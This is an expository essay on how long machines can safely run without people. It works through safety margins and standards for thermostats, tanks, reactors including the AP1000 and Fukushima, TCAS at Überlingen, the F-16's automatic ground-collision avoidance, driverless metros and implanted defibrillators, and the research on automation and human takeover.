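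The house's comfortable margin depends on the weather, the building and the length of the absence. An absence from Friday evening to Monday morning lasts about 62 hours, long enough for the pipes to freeze. At −20°C outdoors the house would reach freezing point in 28 hours. A furnace that sticks on does more harm in mild weather. At 10°C outdoors it would heat the house towards 60°C, passing 35°C after 19 hours. A lightly built house with a time constant of 10 hours would reach freezing point in 11 hours on the original day. The connected thermostat in the earlier example, which sent its warning after two hours, must have been in a light house on a milder day. The formula also treats the house as being at a single temperature, but pipes in a loft or an outside wall freeze well before the living room reaches freezing point.

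### Cut-outs and relief valves

People leave hot-water tanks unattended all day because manufacturers and plumbers fit devices that limit the temperature automatically. The first is the high-limit cut-out, a second temperature switch with its own sensor. It is wired in series with the thermostat's contact, so current reaches the heater only when both are closed. A typical cut-out opens at around 80°C, which the tank in the example would reach about 70 minutes after the fault. The heater then stops and the water slowly cools. The owner has no hot water that evening, but the tank can stay in that state for weeks.

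Many cut-outs stay open until someone presses a reset button. With an automatic reset, the cut-out would close again as the water cooled, the stuck thermostat would let the heater run, and the tank would keep reheating to 80°C. The owner might never learn that the thermostat had failed, and the repeated switching would wear out the only device still protecting her.

If the cut-out also fails, the tank relies on its relief valve. Water in a closed tank under mains pressure can go above 100°C without boiling. If the tank then splits, part of the water turns to steam at once and expands to about 1,600 times its volume, which can wreck a house. A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure gets too high, and on many tanks a heat-sensitive probe also opens it just below 100°C. Hot water then runs to a drain and cold mains water replaces it. Replacing about half a litre of 95°C water a minute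 with water at 10°C removes the heater's full 3 kilowatts, so the valve can hold the tank near 95°C for as long as the mains supply lasts.

Each device has to be separate from the thermostat because the failure of a shared part can disable both at once. If the cut-out used the thermostat's sensor and that sensor had come loose from the tank, both devices would register cool water while the tank boiled. If the cut-out worked by opening the thermostat's contact, a welded contact would disable the cut-out too. The relief valve uses no electricity, so a wiring fault that keeps the heater on cannot also hold the valve shut.

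Standby devices can fail unnoticed. Under IADC's *Maintenance Plan*, the drilling industry's lexicon reprints definitions from an international technical report, ISO/TR 12489, which distinguish safety systems that work continuously from those that act only on request. When a continuous system fails, the hazard follows at once. A system that acts on request is idle most of the time but must still be ready. For example, a cut-out that broke three years ago looks just like a working one until the thermostat sticks.

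Engineers measure this with the average probability of failure on demand, which ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018) defines as the chance that a device has already failed when it is needed, averaged over the time between tests. For a rare fault, it is roughly the failure rate times the test interval, divided by two, because the chance rises from zero just after a test to a maximum just before the next.

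Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cut-out breaks on average once in 100 years and nobody tests it during the tank's 15-year life. The chance that it is broken when needed is about 0.01 × 15 ÷ 2, or 7.5 per cent. If the thermostat sticks on once in 20 years, the water overheats about once in 270 years. With a yearly test of the cut-out, it would overheat about once in 4,000 years. But if half of the thermostat's faults come from its sensor and the cut-out uses the same sensor, the water overheats about once in 37 years, and testing the cut-out or improving its other parts would hardly help.

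For this reason, process engineers do not count a control system as protection against an accident caused by its own failure. The guidance volume of their main standard, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), includes a diagram on keeping a control function independent of whatever starts the accident.

A limit also protects only against extremes of the quantity it measures. In the forum account of the thermostat that stuck on, the furnace's limit switches all worked, but the rooms still got hot enough to melt candles. The switches measure the temperature inside the furnace, so they stop it from overheating and starting a fire, but they don't stop a working furnace from overheating the rooms.

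### What the standards call the time available

The time to harm is called the process safety time in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and in IEC 61511, its counterpart for refineries and chemical plants. Both standards measure it from a failure in the equipment or its ordinary control system, but they end it at slightly different points. In IEC 61511, according to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511*, it ends when the hazardous event would occur if the safety function did nothing. In IEC 61508, as quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, it ends earlier, at the deadline for completing the corrective action.

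The two definitions agree almost exactly for the tank, because the water stops warming soon after the current stops. They differ for a chemical vessel whose contents generate their own heat. Opening the cooling valve takes seconds, but the temperature may climb for several more minutes before the cooling brings it down, so the deadline for acting falls well before the temperature becomes dangerous.

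Neither clock runs all the way to the moment someone gets hurt. Primatech explains that IEC 61511 distinguishes a hazardous event, which can cause harm, from a harmful event, which has caused it. Whether a hazardous event becomes harmful depends on who or what is exposed and whether people can get away. A tank has the same process safety time whether it bursts in an empty garage or beside a child's bedroom.

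A diagram in *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from PTQ, a trade magazine for oil refiners, divides the process safety time into the time until the process reaches the trip point and the time left for the safety function to act. For the tank with its cut-out at 80°C, each part is about 70 minutes. A thermal switch needs a few minutes at most, so it has a wide margin. If the tank instead had only an alarm at 80°C that rang the owner's phone, a neighbour with a key would have the same 70 minutes to reach the fuse box.

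The safety system must be quick enough under worst-case conditions, according to a note in *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants. For the tank, the worst case may be a heating element halfway up rather than a more powerful one. Because warm water rises, an element there warms only the water above it, and the upper half would boil in 70 minutes. The cut-out must therefore sit in the upper half, because one at the bottom would stay cool while the water above it boiled.

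Kenexis, a consultancy whose staff work on these standards, regards the definition of process safety time as only partly useful for deciding how fast the equipment must be. In the *Functional Safety Podcast*, it proposes instead a maximum equipment response time, which applies directly to the sensor, the logic and the valve. The complaint is reasonable, because process safety time describes the plant, and someone still has to subtract the trip delay and the time the process takes to respond before an instrument buyer can use it.

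ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, uses a stricter limit called the fault tolerant time interval. This is the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, and a car's safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react within it. Suppose a power steering fault accelerates a car sideways at 2 metres per second squared and the next lane begins a metre away. The car crosses the line after one second, so if the software takes 0.3 seconds to detect the fault, it has 0.7 seconds left to cut power to the steering motor and stop the drift.

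Engineers find this interval harder to establish than its definition suggests. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) says that ISO 26262 requires companies to identify the interval and divide it up but gives very little guidance on how. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) reports that engineers can record precisely when a fault occurs but still judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins.

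This is a weakness, since safety engineers use that number to decide whether a machine may be left alone. Two people who calculate the tank's time to harm will agree, because water boils at a known temperature. They may well disagree about when a drifting car becomes dangerous, possibly by as much as the whole interval.

### Reactors that need no operator for three days

A nuclear reactor is a harder case because switching it off does not stop the heating. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive fragments in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. They produce 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full heat just after shutdown, a little over 1 per cent after an hour, and roughly half a per cent after three days. The AP1000, a design by the American company Westinghouse, produces about 3,400 megawatts of heat at full power. Half a per cent of that is 17 megawatts,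 as much as 1,700 of the furnaces in the example above. If nothing carries this heat away, the cooling water boils off and the fuel melts.

Most older plants remove the heat with electric pumps, which need the grid or diesel generators. The AP1000's emergency cooling works without pumps, using gravity, stored energy and the tendency of hot water to rise above cold, according to *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, part of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety review. Engineers call this passive cooling. Hot water from the reactor rises into a heat exchanger submerged in a large tank inside the building, gives up its heat, and sinks back to the core. The water in the tank eventually boils, and the steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment vessel that encloses the reactor, then drains back into the tank. Water from a second tank, on the roof, runs down the outside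 of the vessel and evaporates into the passing air.

If this loop is not enough, valves lower the pressure in the reactor until water from the inner tank can flow in by gravity. According to an NRC training manual, compressed gas also drives in some of the emergency water.

The NRC expects such passive systems to work for 72 hours after an accident without operators or outside help. After that, pumps may have to refill the tanks or take over the cooling. The system works only as long as its water lasts, just as the relief valve's protection depends on the mains supply. Westinghouse's *AP1000 Station Blackout* also says that no human intervention is needed for up to 72 hours, and that the first four units entered commercial operation in 2018 and early 2019. A slide presentation by Oriani (2019) quotes the NRC's post-Fukushima task force, which credited the AP1000 with an "inherent 72-hour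 coping capability". Makers of smaller reactors claim longer periods. *Plant Safety in Response to Extreme Events* says that NuScale's plant, whose modules sit in an underground pool, can go 30 days without added water, by which time the fuel gives off so little heat that natural convection can deal with it.

The evidence for the 72 hours comes from tests and calculations, and the NRC's reviewers had reservations about both. Gravity and density differences push weakly, so a check valve that a pump would force open might stick. The industry also had little operating experience with such systems. Westinghouse changed some valves, and tests narrowed the uncertainty, but the reviewers wrote that some remained. They therefore extended their oversight to the plant's ordinary pumps and diesel generators, although Westinghouse's formal safety analysis generally does not rely on them. Passive cooling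 also still needs valves, which either use battery power, move to a safe position when they lose compressed air, or open and close with the flow.

A later dispute over condensation shows how a claim about unattended operation can go too far. Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document* stated that the heat exchanger and the containment cooling could remove the heat "for an indefinite time". That depends on nearly all the steam returning to the tank as water. When Duke Energy, which planned two AP1000s in Levy County, Florida, revised the analysis of the returning water, NRC staff questioned how long the cooling would last. Duke Energy's *Departures and Exemption Requests* lists the resulting design change, the addition of downspouts.

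*Draft Responses and AP1000 DCD Mark-ups for Levy Condensate Return RAI Questions*, which Waters (2014) forwarded to the NRC, claimed that the heat exchanger would run for at least 72 hours "with limited operator action to prolong its operation". Without that action, the plant would at some point open its valves and switch to gravity injection, which also keeps the core cool but floods parts of the building and costs far more to clean up. The analysis assumed that operators would postpone the switch so that the heat exchanger could run for the full three days. The core would therefore stay safe for 72 hours without an operator, but protecting the owner's investment may require one sooner. Duke Energy (2014) proposed replacing the original wording with "an extended period of time", on the assumption that the condensate returns. NRC staff thought the altered system could probably last substantially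 longer than 72 hours, so the correction concerned the wording and the proof more than the likely performance.

Gundersen (2011), an engineer writing for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, went further and argued that the NRC had not adequately examined leaks from the containment after an accident. His worry has a basis in the design, because air flows past the steel containment vessel and out of the building, and a hole in the steel would release radioactive gas into that air. The NRC still certified the amended design in December 2011.

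### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, from almost every source of power. The plant already had cooling that could run without mains or generator power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix A*, though people often cite the accident as the case for passive cooling because the pumps stopped. Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, in which steam from the reactor rises into tubes inside a tank of water, condenses and runs back by gravity. Units 2 and 3 had pumps driven by steam from the reactor. The accident is therefore a fair test of machines that have to cool a reactor while nobody can intervene.

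The first fifty minutes went as planned. According to the IAEA's *Unit 1 Sequence of Events*, the earthquake struck at 14:46 and Unit 1 shut itself down. The diesel generators started within about a minute, and the isolation condensers at 14:52. The condensers cooled the reactor faster than the permitted 55 degrees an hour, so operators stopped them, then switched one on and off to hold the pressure steady. The operators last stopped it at 15:34, two minutes before a wave 14 to 15 metres high reached the station.

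The flood drowned Unit 1's generators, power panels and batteries, and the control room lost its instruments. It also triggered a fail-safe, a battery-powered circuit that guarded the condenser against a broken pipe. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) explains that if the circuit lost power, it responded as though a pipe had broken and signaled all four valves to close. Closing them is the right response to a broken pipe, because it keeps radioactive steam in, but in a blackout it shut off the only cooling the reactor had. The two valves inside the containment ran on generator power, and apparently received enough of it to close most of the way before it failed. Science Council of Japan (2017) also estimates that the valves closed almost completely. Nobody could reopen the inner valves without power or reach them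 by hand, and their exact position will remain unknown until someone can go in and look.

The operators at first assumed the condenser was working. Around 17:15, staff estimated that the water would drop below the top of the fuel in an hour. At 18:18 some indicator lights came back, and the crew saw that the outer valves were closed. They opened them, saw steam for a few minutes, and closed one again at 18:25. By about 18:30, three hours after the blackout, they were convinced that the condenser had failed. The emergency centre elsewhere on the site, which was directing the response, did not fully understand this until 23:50. A fire engine pumped in the first water at about 04:00 the next morning, but radiation drove the crew away, and continuous pumping began only at 05:46. By then the fuel had melted or broken up, and hydrogen from it blew off the top of the building that afternoon.

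For Unit 1, the time to harm was a few hours and the time to correction was at least twelve. Noticing and understanding the fault took three of those hours in the control room and eight in the emergency centre.

Unit 2 lost all its power in the same flood but kept its cooling for nearly 70 hours. Its operators had started a steam-driven pump just before the power failed, and the pump's valves happened to be open and stayed open. It ran until about 13:30 on 14 March, while nobody could monitor or control it. That would have been ample time to bring in other pumps, but the available fire engines were busy at Units 1 and 3, and nobody connected one to Unit 2 until after 23:00 that night. When operators released the pressure to let water in, they uncovered the core.

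At Unit 3 the batteries survived, so the operators could read the instruments and work the controls for more than a day. Early on 13 March they feared that a steam-driven pump was about to fail and shut it down by hand before they had the planned replacement working. Damage began less than two hours later, and the core went without cooling for more than six hours.

By the evening of 11 March, Unit 1 met almost none of the safety engineers' conditions, so the accident does not refute them. It does show how confident a plant's owners can be in safeguards that a single event will remove. The two generators and the set of batteries stood in the path of the same water, though they look independent on a wiring diagram. The best evidence for real independence comes from the same site, where one generator at Unit 6 stood above the flood and needed no seawater for cooling. It kept running and also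 supplied Unit 5 through a cable that workers installed overnight, so neither reactor melted.

The AP1000 would have withstood the same wave better. According to the replies that Waters forwarded, the parts that start its heat exchanger move to their safe position when all power fails, so a blackout turns the cooling on, whereas at Unit 1 it turned the cooling off. Most of the equipment and water needed for cooling is also inside the containment or the thick building around it.

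Gravity injection, the second method, is more vulnerable because it needs battery power to open its valves, and the flood destroyed batteries. The same replies estimate a chance of about one in a million per reactor per year that a plant would have to fall back on gravity injection because its heat exchanger had fallen short after a blackout. The estimate multiplies a 12 per cent yearly chance of losing the grid by a 2 per cent chance that both generators fail, and then by the chances of a slow repair and unusually high heat. This is sound if the grid, the generators and the repair crews fail for separate reasons, but at Fukushima the same earthquake cut off the grid and caused the tsunami that disabled the generators and blocked the roads.

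Whether 72 hours is long enough depends on how quickly help can reach a damaged site. At Fukushima, a truck with a mobile generator arrived about six and a half hours after the blackout, and military fire engines began to arrive after about fourteen. Three days would probably have been enough for a plant with intact fuel and buildings that people could still enter. But fire engines would be scarce again at a site with several such reactors, because the same wave would start the 72 hours for all of them and their roof tanks would run low at about the same time.

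## The view that human intervention can make things worse

Operators had interrupted a reactor's cooling by hand before Fukushima's Unit 3. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators misjudged the state of the reactor and cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically. Such cases support a third view of unattended machines, that a person who can step in is not always a safeguard. Supporters of this view think that in some tasks people should leave the machine alone or do what it tells them. They can accept that machines fail, and claim only that, for the task in question, a machine alone does less harm than a machine with a supervisor.

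### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, which considered chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervisors do so badly, though she did not argue for removing them. Designers automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable, and then leave that same operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate. The operator therefore spends most of the time watching and has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong.

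Physical skills decay without use, so an operator who has only watched a process for years may control it like a novice when a fault forces them to take over. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new temperature or flow with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. The out-of-practice operator also cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections.

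An operator who has to take over from a machine at once also lacks knowledge of the present situation, because there is no time to build it up. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

As automation becomes more reliable, operators get less practice at taking over. Suppose a plant needs someone to take over once every two years and five crews share the shifts. Each crew then handles such an event about once every ten years. If engineers make the automatic control five times as reliable, each crew handles one about every 50 years, so most operators retire without ever having done it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

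Bainbridge also didn't think that people could simply watch for trouble. Experiments on vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively monitor a display on which very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to check a computer's decisions as it makes them when the computer was given the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person.

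Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot made up for a failing engine, so the pilot did not know about the problem until the autopilot could no longer cope. The jet fell thousands of feet over the Pacific before the crew recovered it. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the aircraft pull to one side.

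Bainbridge's remedy depends on how much time there is to respond. Where a process can safely drift for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. Where it fails within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not build one and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process at all. Her argument therefore favours removing the person only where a dependable machine can take over.

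### Experiments on taking back control

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how well people take over when automation fails, using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. They compared five levels of control: participants made every decision themselves, the program advised them, it acted with their consent, it acted unless they vetoed it, or it decided everything. Then the program failed, and the participants had to decide alone. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually. They could still report basic facts about the situation but understood less well what those facts meant, so putting more data on their screens would not have solved the problem. Endsley and Kiris attributed most of this loss of understanding to the change from doing the task to watching it.

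Kaber and Endsley continued this work with thirty university students, who tried to eliminate coloured boxes on a screen before the boxes reached the centre. The experiment compared ten levels of automation, which differed in how much of the work the computer did. In some of the ten-minute trials, the automation cut out three times at random intervals, each time leaving the student in manual control for a minute. While the automation was working, students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, the 1999 article on the experiment, reports that students recovered worse from the failures when the computer had been carrying out the task for them. Students also did worse when they worked out the options jointly with the computer than when either did so alone.

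The same trade-off appears across 18 experiments that compared more automation with less. The rank correlation between automation and performance runs from −1 (more automation always goes with worse performance) to +1 (always with better). It averaged +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when people had to take the task back. In the experiments where automation went beyond analysing information to choosing the action, the averages were +0.68 and −0.90, although very few of them measured the return to manual control. Most of the 18 experiments tested students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported in 2020 that qualified nuclear operators in realistic simulators did not show the predicted trade-off, so training and experience may reduce it.

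Supervisors may also make mistakes because the machine does. *Safety in Avionics* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports an experiment in which participants with a computer aid made the wrong response 65 per cent of the time when it prompted them falsely, even though their instruments contradicted it. When the computer stayed silent about something the gauges clearly showed, they missed it 41 per cent of the time, while participants without the aid missed only 3 per cent of the same events. The aid did improve performance when it was right, but these results make it harder to assume that a person will catch its errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) makes the related point that over-reliance on an AI system erodes a user's ability to control it.

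This evidence does not by itself favour removing the supervisor over providing better tools. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) argues for better tools. Barshi, who studies pilots and controllers at NASA, considers being on the loop the hardest of the three positions and gives the example of having to supervise a coffee maker all night. He borrows Dekker and Woods's description of the dangerous machine as "strong, silent, and wrong", and thinks designers can at least stop it being silent. One of his examples is the Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983, which had probably strayed partly because the pilots did not notice that the autopilot had stayed in the wrong mode. Barshi wants clearer displays, better training and a habit of expecting surprises. These measures are sensible for a ten-hour flight but offer little when the person has only a few seconds.

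### The collision over Überlingen

Airliners carry a device called TCAS (traffic collision avoidance system), which signals the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their replies to estimate when each will be closest. Up to 35 seconds before then, depending on the altitude, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, which the pilots carry out themselves. Two jets approaching head-on at a combined 1,700 kilometres per hour are about 16 kilometres apart 35 seconds before they would meet. If both have the device, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one jet is instructed to climb and the other to descend.

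On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying mostly schoolchildren and a Boeing cargo jet were on a collision course over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was working alone while a colleague rested, noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's crew received TCAS advice to climb and the Boeing's crew received advice to descend. The Boeing descended, and the Tupolev's crew, who now had two opposite orders, kept descending too. The controller, whose screen did not show the TCAS advice, repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advice to climb, killing all 71 people on board.

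The aircraft would have moved apart if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The controller's instruction might well have worked too if TCAS had been silent and the Boeing had stayed level. The instruction was reasonable, but it became fatal because one crew followed it while the other followed TCAS.

German investigators found several further causes. Maintenance work had disabled the controller's visual collision warning and the telephone lines, and the rules did not say clearly which instruction a pilot should follow. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets the rules of flight, made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The accident shows that one authority has to prevail in the last half-minute, and that only TCAS can instruct both crews at once. It is not evidence that controllers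 are worse than TCAS at keeping aircraft apart, and they still do nearly all of that work.

The device's software could reverse its advice when an aircraft did not comply, but it failed to do so at Überlingen, where both aircraft were descending. A later version corrects this. Some Airbus aircraft now also let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, which removes the delay while a surprised pilot reacts.

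### A fighter that pulls itself up

The F-16, an American fighter jet, can turn so hard that blood drains from the pilot's head. A pilot who faints in a dive cannot respond to a warning. Other pilots lose track of which way is up or concentrate on a target for too long. According to US Air Force figures, flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounted for about a quarter of the F-16s the service lost and three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

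Since 2014 the Air Force has fitted newer F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It uses a digital map of the terrain and the aircraft's position and speed to continuously calculate the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. The system does nothing as long as this escape path clears the ground by a safety margin. When the path is about to lose that margin, the system flies the escape and then returns control to the pilot.

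The difficult design choice was when the system should act. If it pulled up too early, it would interfere with low flying and attacks, and pilots would switch it off. Test pilots therefore flew at terrain to find the point by which an alert pilot would have pulled up, and engineers set the system to act later than that. By the time it takes over, the pilot has almost certainly failed to notice the danger or cannot respond. The pilot can override the manoeuvre, but not while unconscious.

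In a cockpit recording that became public in 2016, a student passes out in a hard turn, and the jet dives at over 600 knots while his instructor calls to him on the radio to recover. The jet's automatic recovery system pulls it out of the dive before the student is fully awake. By counts from the early 2020s, the system had saved about a dozen aircraft, and the total has probably risen since. Each case depends on a reconstruction of what would have happened without the system, but it is hard to doubt that this jet would have crashed.

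### Metros with no staff on board

Metros with unstaffed trains are better evidence for sustained operation, because they run all day rather than for a few seconds. Lille opened such a line in 1983, and Paris finished converting its oldest line in 2012. According to UITP, the international association of public transport, the world's unstaffed lines passed a combined 1,000 kilometres in 2018.

One computer drives the train, and a separate protection system limits its speed. At every moment the protection system calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop before the next train or the end of the track. If the guaranteed braking is a and the free distance is d, that speed is

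v = √(2ad).

A train that brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared and has 200 metres of free track ahead has a speed limit of about 18 metres per second (64 kilometres per hour), minus an allowance for the time the brakes take to respond. If it goes faster, the protection system applies the brakes. Fences, tunnels and often platform doors keep people off the track. Staff in a control room watch the whole line and can stop trains, so they are on the loop for the timetable but out of the loop for the braking of any particular train.

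This kind of protection prevents some of the accidents that have happened under drivers. At Moorgate station in London in 1975, a driver ran his train into the end wall of a dead-end tunnel, and 43 people died. In Valencia in 2006, a train took a curve at about twice the permitted speed and derailed, also killing 43. Unattended metros have had accidents, but no comparable disaster is on record. In Osaka in 1993, a train failed to stop at its terminus and injured more than 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire prevented the motors from receiving the order to change direction, and the train left the terminus backwards, hit the buffers and injured 14. In Shanghai in 2022, a passenger died after becoming trapped between a train and the platform doors on a line built for unattended running.

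A driver in the Yokohama cab might have braked in time, but human intervention can also cause accidents. The worst recent accident on a driverless line happened in Kuala Lumpur in 2021, when an employee who was driving an empty train by hand took it in the wrong direction and hit an automatic train head-on, injuring more than 200 people.

The good safety record of unattended lines is hard to attribute to the absence of a driver. These lines are mostly new, separate from other traffic and well protected, and they might have been nearly as safe with a driver. The record does support the more modest claim that a driver adds little safety where an independent system already prevents collisions and excessive speed.

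### The implanted defibrillator

Metros and jets still have people nearby, but a defibrillator implanted in someone's chest works for years with nobody watching and has to decide by itself when to give a shock. It senses the heartbeat through a wire in the heart. If the lower chambers start to quiver instead of pumping, the patient loses consciousness within about ten seconds, and without treatment the chance of survival falls by roughly seven to ten percentage points a minute. If a cardiologist took five minutes to look at the trace and approve a shock, the patient would lose between a third and a half of their chance of survival. In the terms used for the thermostat, the time to harm is shorter than any realistic time to correction.

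Whether the device treats a fast rhythm usually depends on the rhythm's rate and duration, with some further checks on its pattern. The device can respond with a burst of small pacing pulses, which the patient may not feel, or with a strong shock. But the heart also beats faster during exercise, and a disturbance in its upper chambers can speed it up without endangering life. Treatment for such rhythms is called inappropriate. A shock to a conscious person is very painful, and pacing can turn a harmless rhythm into a dangerous one.

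Doctors therefore have to choose how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, before the device acts. Arthur Moss and colleagues tested that choice in MADIT-RIT, a trial they published in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients who had not yet had a life-threatening rhythm to one of three settings and followed them for 1.4 years on average.

| Setting | When the device treats | Patients | Received inappropriate therapy | Died |
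|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 170–199 beats a minute for 2.5 seconds; 200 or more for 1 second | 514 | 20% | 34 (6.6%) |
| High-rate | 200 or more for 2.5 seconds | 500 | 4% | 16 (3.2%) |
| Delayed | 170–199 for 60 seconds; 200–249 for 12 seconds; 250 or more for 2.5 seconds | 486 | 5% | 21 (4.3%) |

Most of the inappropriate treatments were pacing. Inappropriate shocks were rarer and fell by about half under both new settings. Patients did not faint significantly more often. Appropriate treatments also fell, from 22 per cent of patients to 9 and 6 per cent, which suggests that many fast rhythms treated under the conventional setting would have stopped by themselves.

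The high-rate setting cut the risk of death by about 55 per cent. The delayed setting cut it by about 44 per cent, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Only 71 patients died in all, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the trial could not establish why fewer died. A manufacturer of the devices funded the trial. But the drop in inappropriate therapy is too large to be due to chance.

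MADIT-RIT supports leaving the defibrillator alone, since no supervisor could have approved those treatments in time. It also shows how an unattended machine can be set badly for years without anyone knowing. Surgeons implanted the first defibrillator in 1980, and doctors programmed later ones to act quickly because a late shock seemed more dangerous than an early one. A doctor who found a record of an inappropriate shock could adjust that patient's device, but only a comparison of many patients could show that the usual settings triggered treatment too soon.

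Nobody can intervene quickly when the device itself is faulty either. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling a type of wire after doctors had implanted about 268,000 of them. The wire could fracture, and the device could register the electrical noise from the break as a racing heart. Some patients received repeated shocks while awake. Hospital staff can suspend the shocks by holding a magnet over the device, but a patient at home usually has to wait for an ambulance. The device limits the number of shocks in each episode, but new noise can start another episode. Even so, for patients at high enough risk, these harms are smaller than the harm of having no device.

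### Heller's argument about soldiers

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) asks whether the same reasoning extends to weapons. Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and carries out decisions reliably. He says decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists. Danger and uncertainty, both common in combat, distort human judgement. He thinks it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war better than human soldiers ever have.

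He also rejects the idea that such a weapon decides to kill. It carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so the decision was made by whoever determined what kinds of people and objects it would attack. This is close to Samuel's reply to Wiener. Heller proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", which moves the decisive human judgement from the moment of attack to the approval of the weapon.

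Heller is right that anyone who rejects a machine because it makes mistakes has to say how many mistakes people make in the same job, and the Korean airliner is a reminder that the number is not small. But the weakness of human judgement does not make a machine reliable. Heller's claim about future weapons is a forecast, and no one has compared autonomous weapons with soldiers on the same difficult decisions in war. A lower average error rate would also not answer Scharre's worry that identical weapons can all make the same mistake at once. Heller answers the moral objection separately, partly by denying that the weapon decides anything.

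Heller himself thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that democratic states may go to war more readily if the weapons reduce casualties among soldiers and civilians. He adds that most modern weapons have had that effect.

### Whether the successes carry over

One objection to this view is that its best examples are narrow, long-tested and mostly brief. The F-16's system has one manoeuvre, and TCAS advises only on moving up or down. A defibrillator acts for seconds on a signal it can measure, and engineers can list nearly every state a metro train may be in. In each case, people can tell afterwards whether the machine was right. A machine that plans its own steps towards a general goal has none of these advantages, so the record of the narrow machines is weak evidence of how it will behave.

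How long a system runs without human intervention matters less than what it has to do. Metros can run all day without staff, and implanted defibrillators monitor the heart for years. Like the F-16's system, they use a simple measurement to trigger one of a few possible actions, which engineers can test against known dangers. For the jet and the defibrillator, doing nothing is also usually the right choice, so designers can make them wait until the danger is clear.

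Limiting an automatic system to a narrow task does not make it safe either. Boeing gave its 737 MAX airliner a function that pushed the nose down for a few seconds when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. The function relied on a single sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings set it off on two flights, and 346 people died. The pilots could have stopped it with a pair of switches, but they first had to work out which of several alarms mattered. The F-16's system acts after an alert pilot would have acted, whereas Boeing's function pushed the nose down against pilots who were flying correctly. Anyone who takes authority away from a person therefore has to show that the machine will use it only when the person has failed or cannot act.

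Anyone who makes this reply also accepts that the person should stay out of some tasks, so the dispute is now over which ones. Advocates of wider automation could settle many of these disputes by testing the machine alone, the person alone and both together on the same cases, as the laboratory experiments did with a few dozen students. For most open-ended tasks, they would first have to agree on what counts as a correct outcome, which a metro operator can take for granted.

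## Whether people notice and act in time

A person who can stop a machine may still fail to do so in time. Supporters of the strict view hope that better displays and training will make such failures rare. Safety engineers plan for these failures and have quantified how much to rely on a human response.

### Thirty minutes without help

Nuclear designers usually assume that operators will do nothing useful in the first half-hour of an emergency. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, calls for safety systems to start automatically for any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes, and to keep the plant safe for that long by themselves. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as a possible minimum time to allow for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere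 in the plant.

Suppose an operator needs 12 minutes to understand a fault and 5 minutes to open a valve. She would probably finish 17 minutes after the alarm, but safety analysts are not allowed to assume that she starts opening the valve before minute 30, so they count it as open at minute 35. If the reactor needs the water by minute 25, the designers have to make the valve open automatically.

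Operators may still act sooner, but the design must not depend on it. ONR reasons that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault, when they are stressed and face many alarms at once. For the same reason, it doesn't want operators to be able to switch off a safety system that is responding correctly.

The 30-minute figure is a design principle that makes companies build large enough safety systems. ONR acknowledges that it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, and accepts exceptions for simple tasks. For example, ONR may credit a crane driver with a much faster response because she is already watching the load, only a few things can go wrong, and the right response is always to stop.

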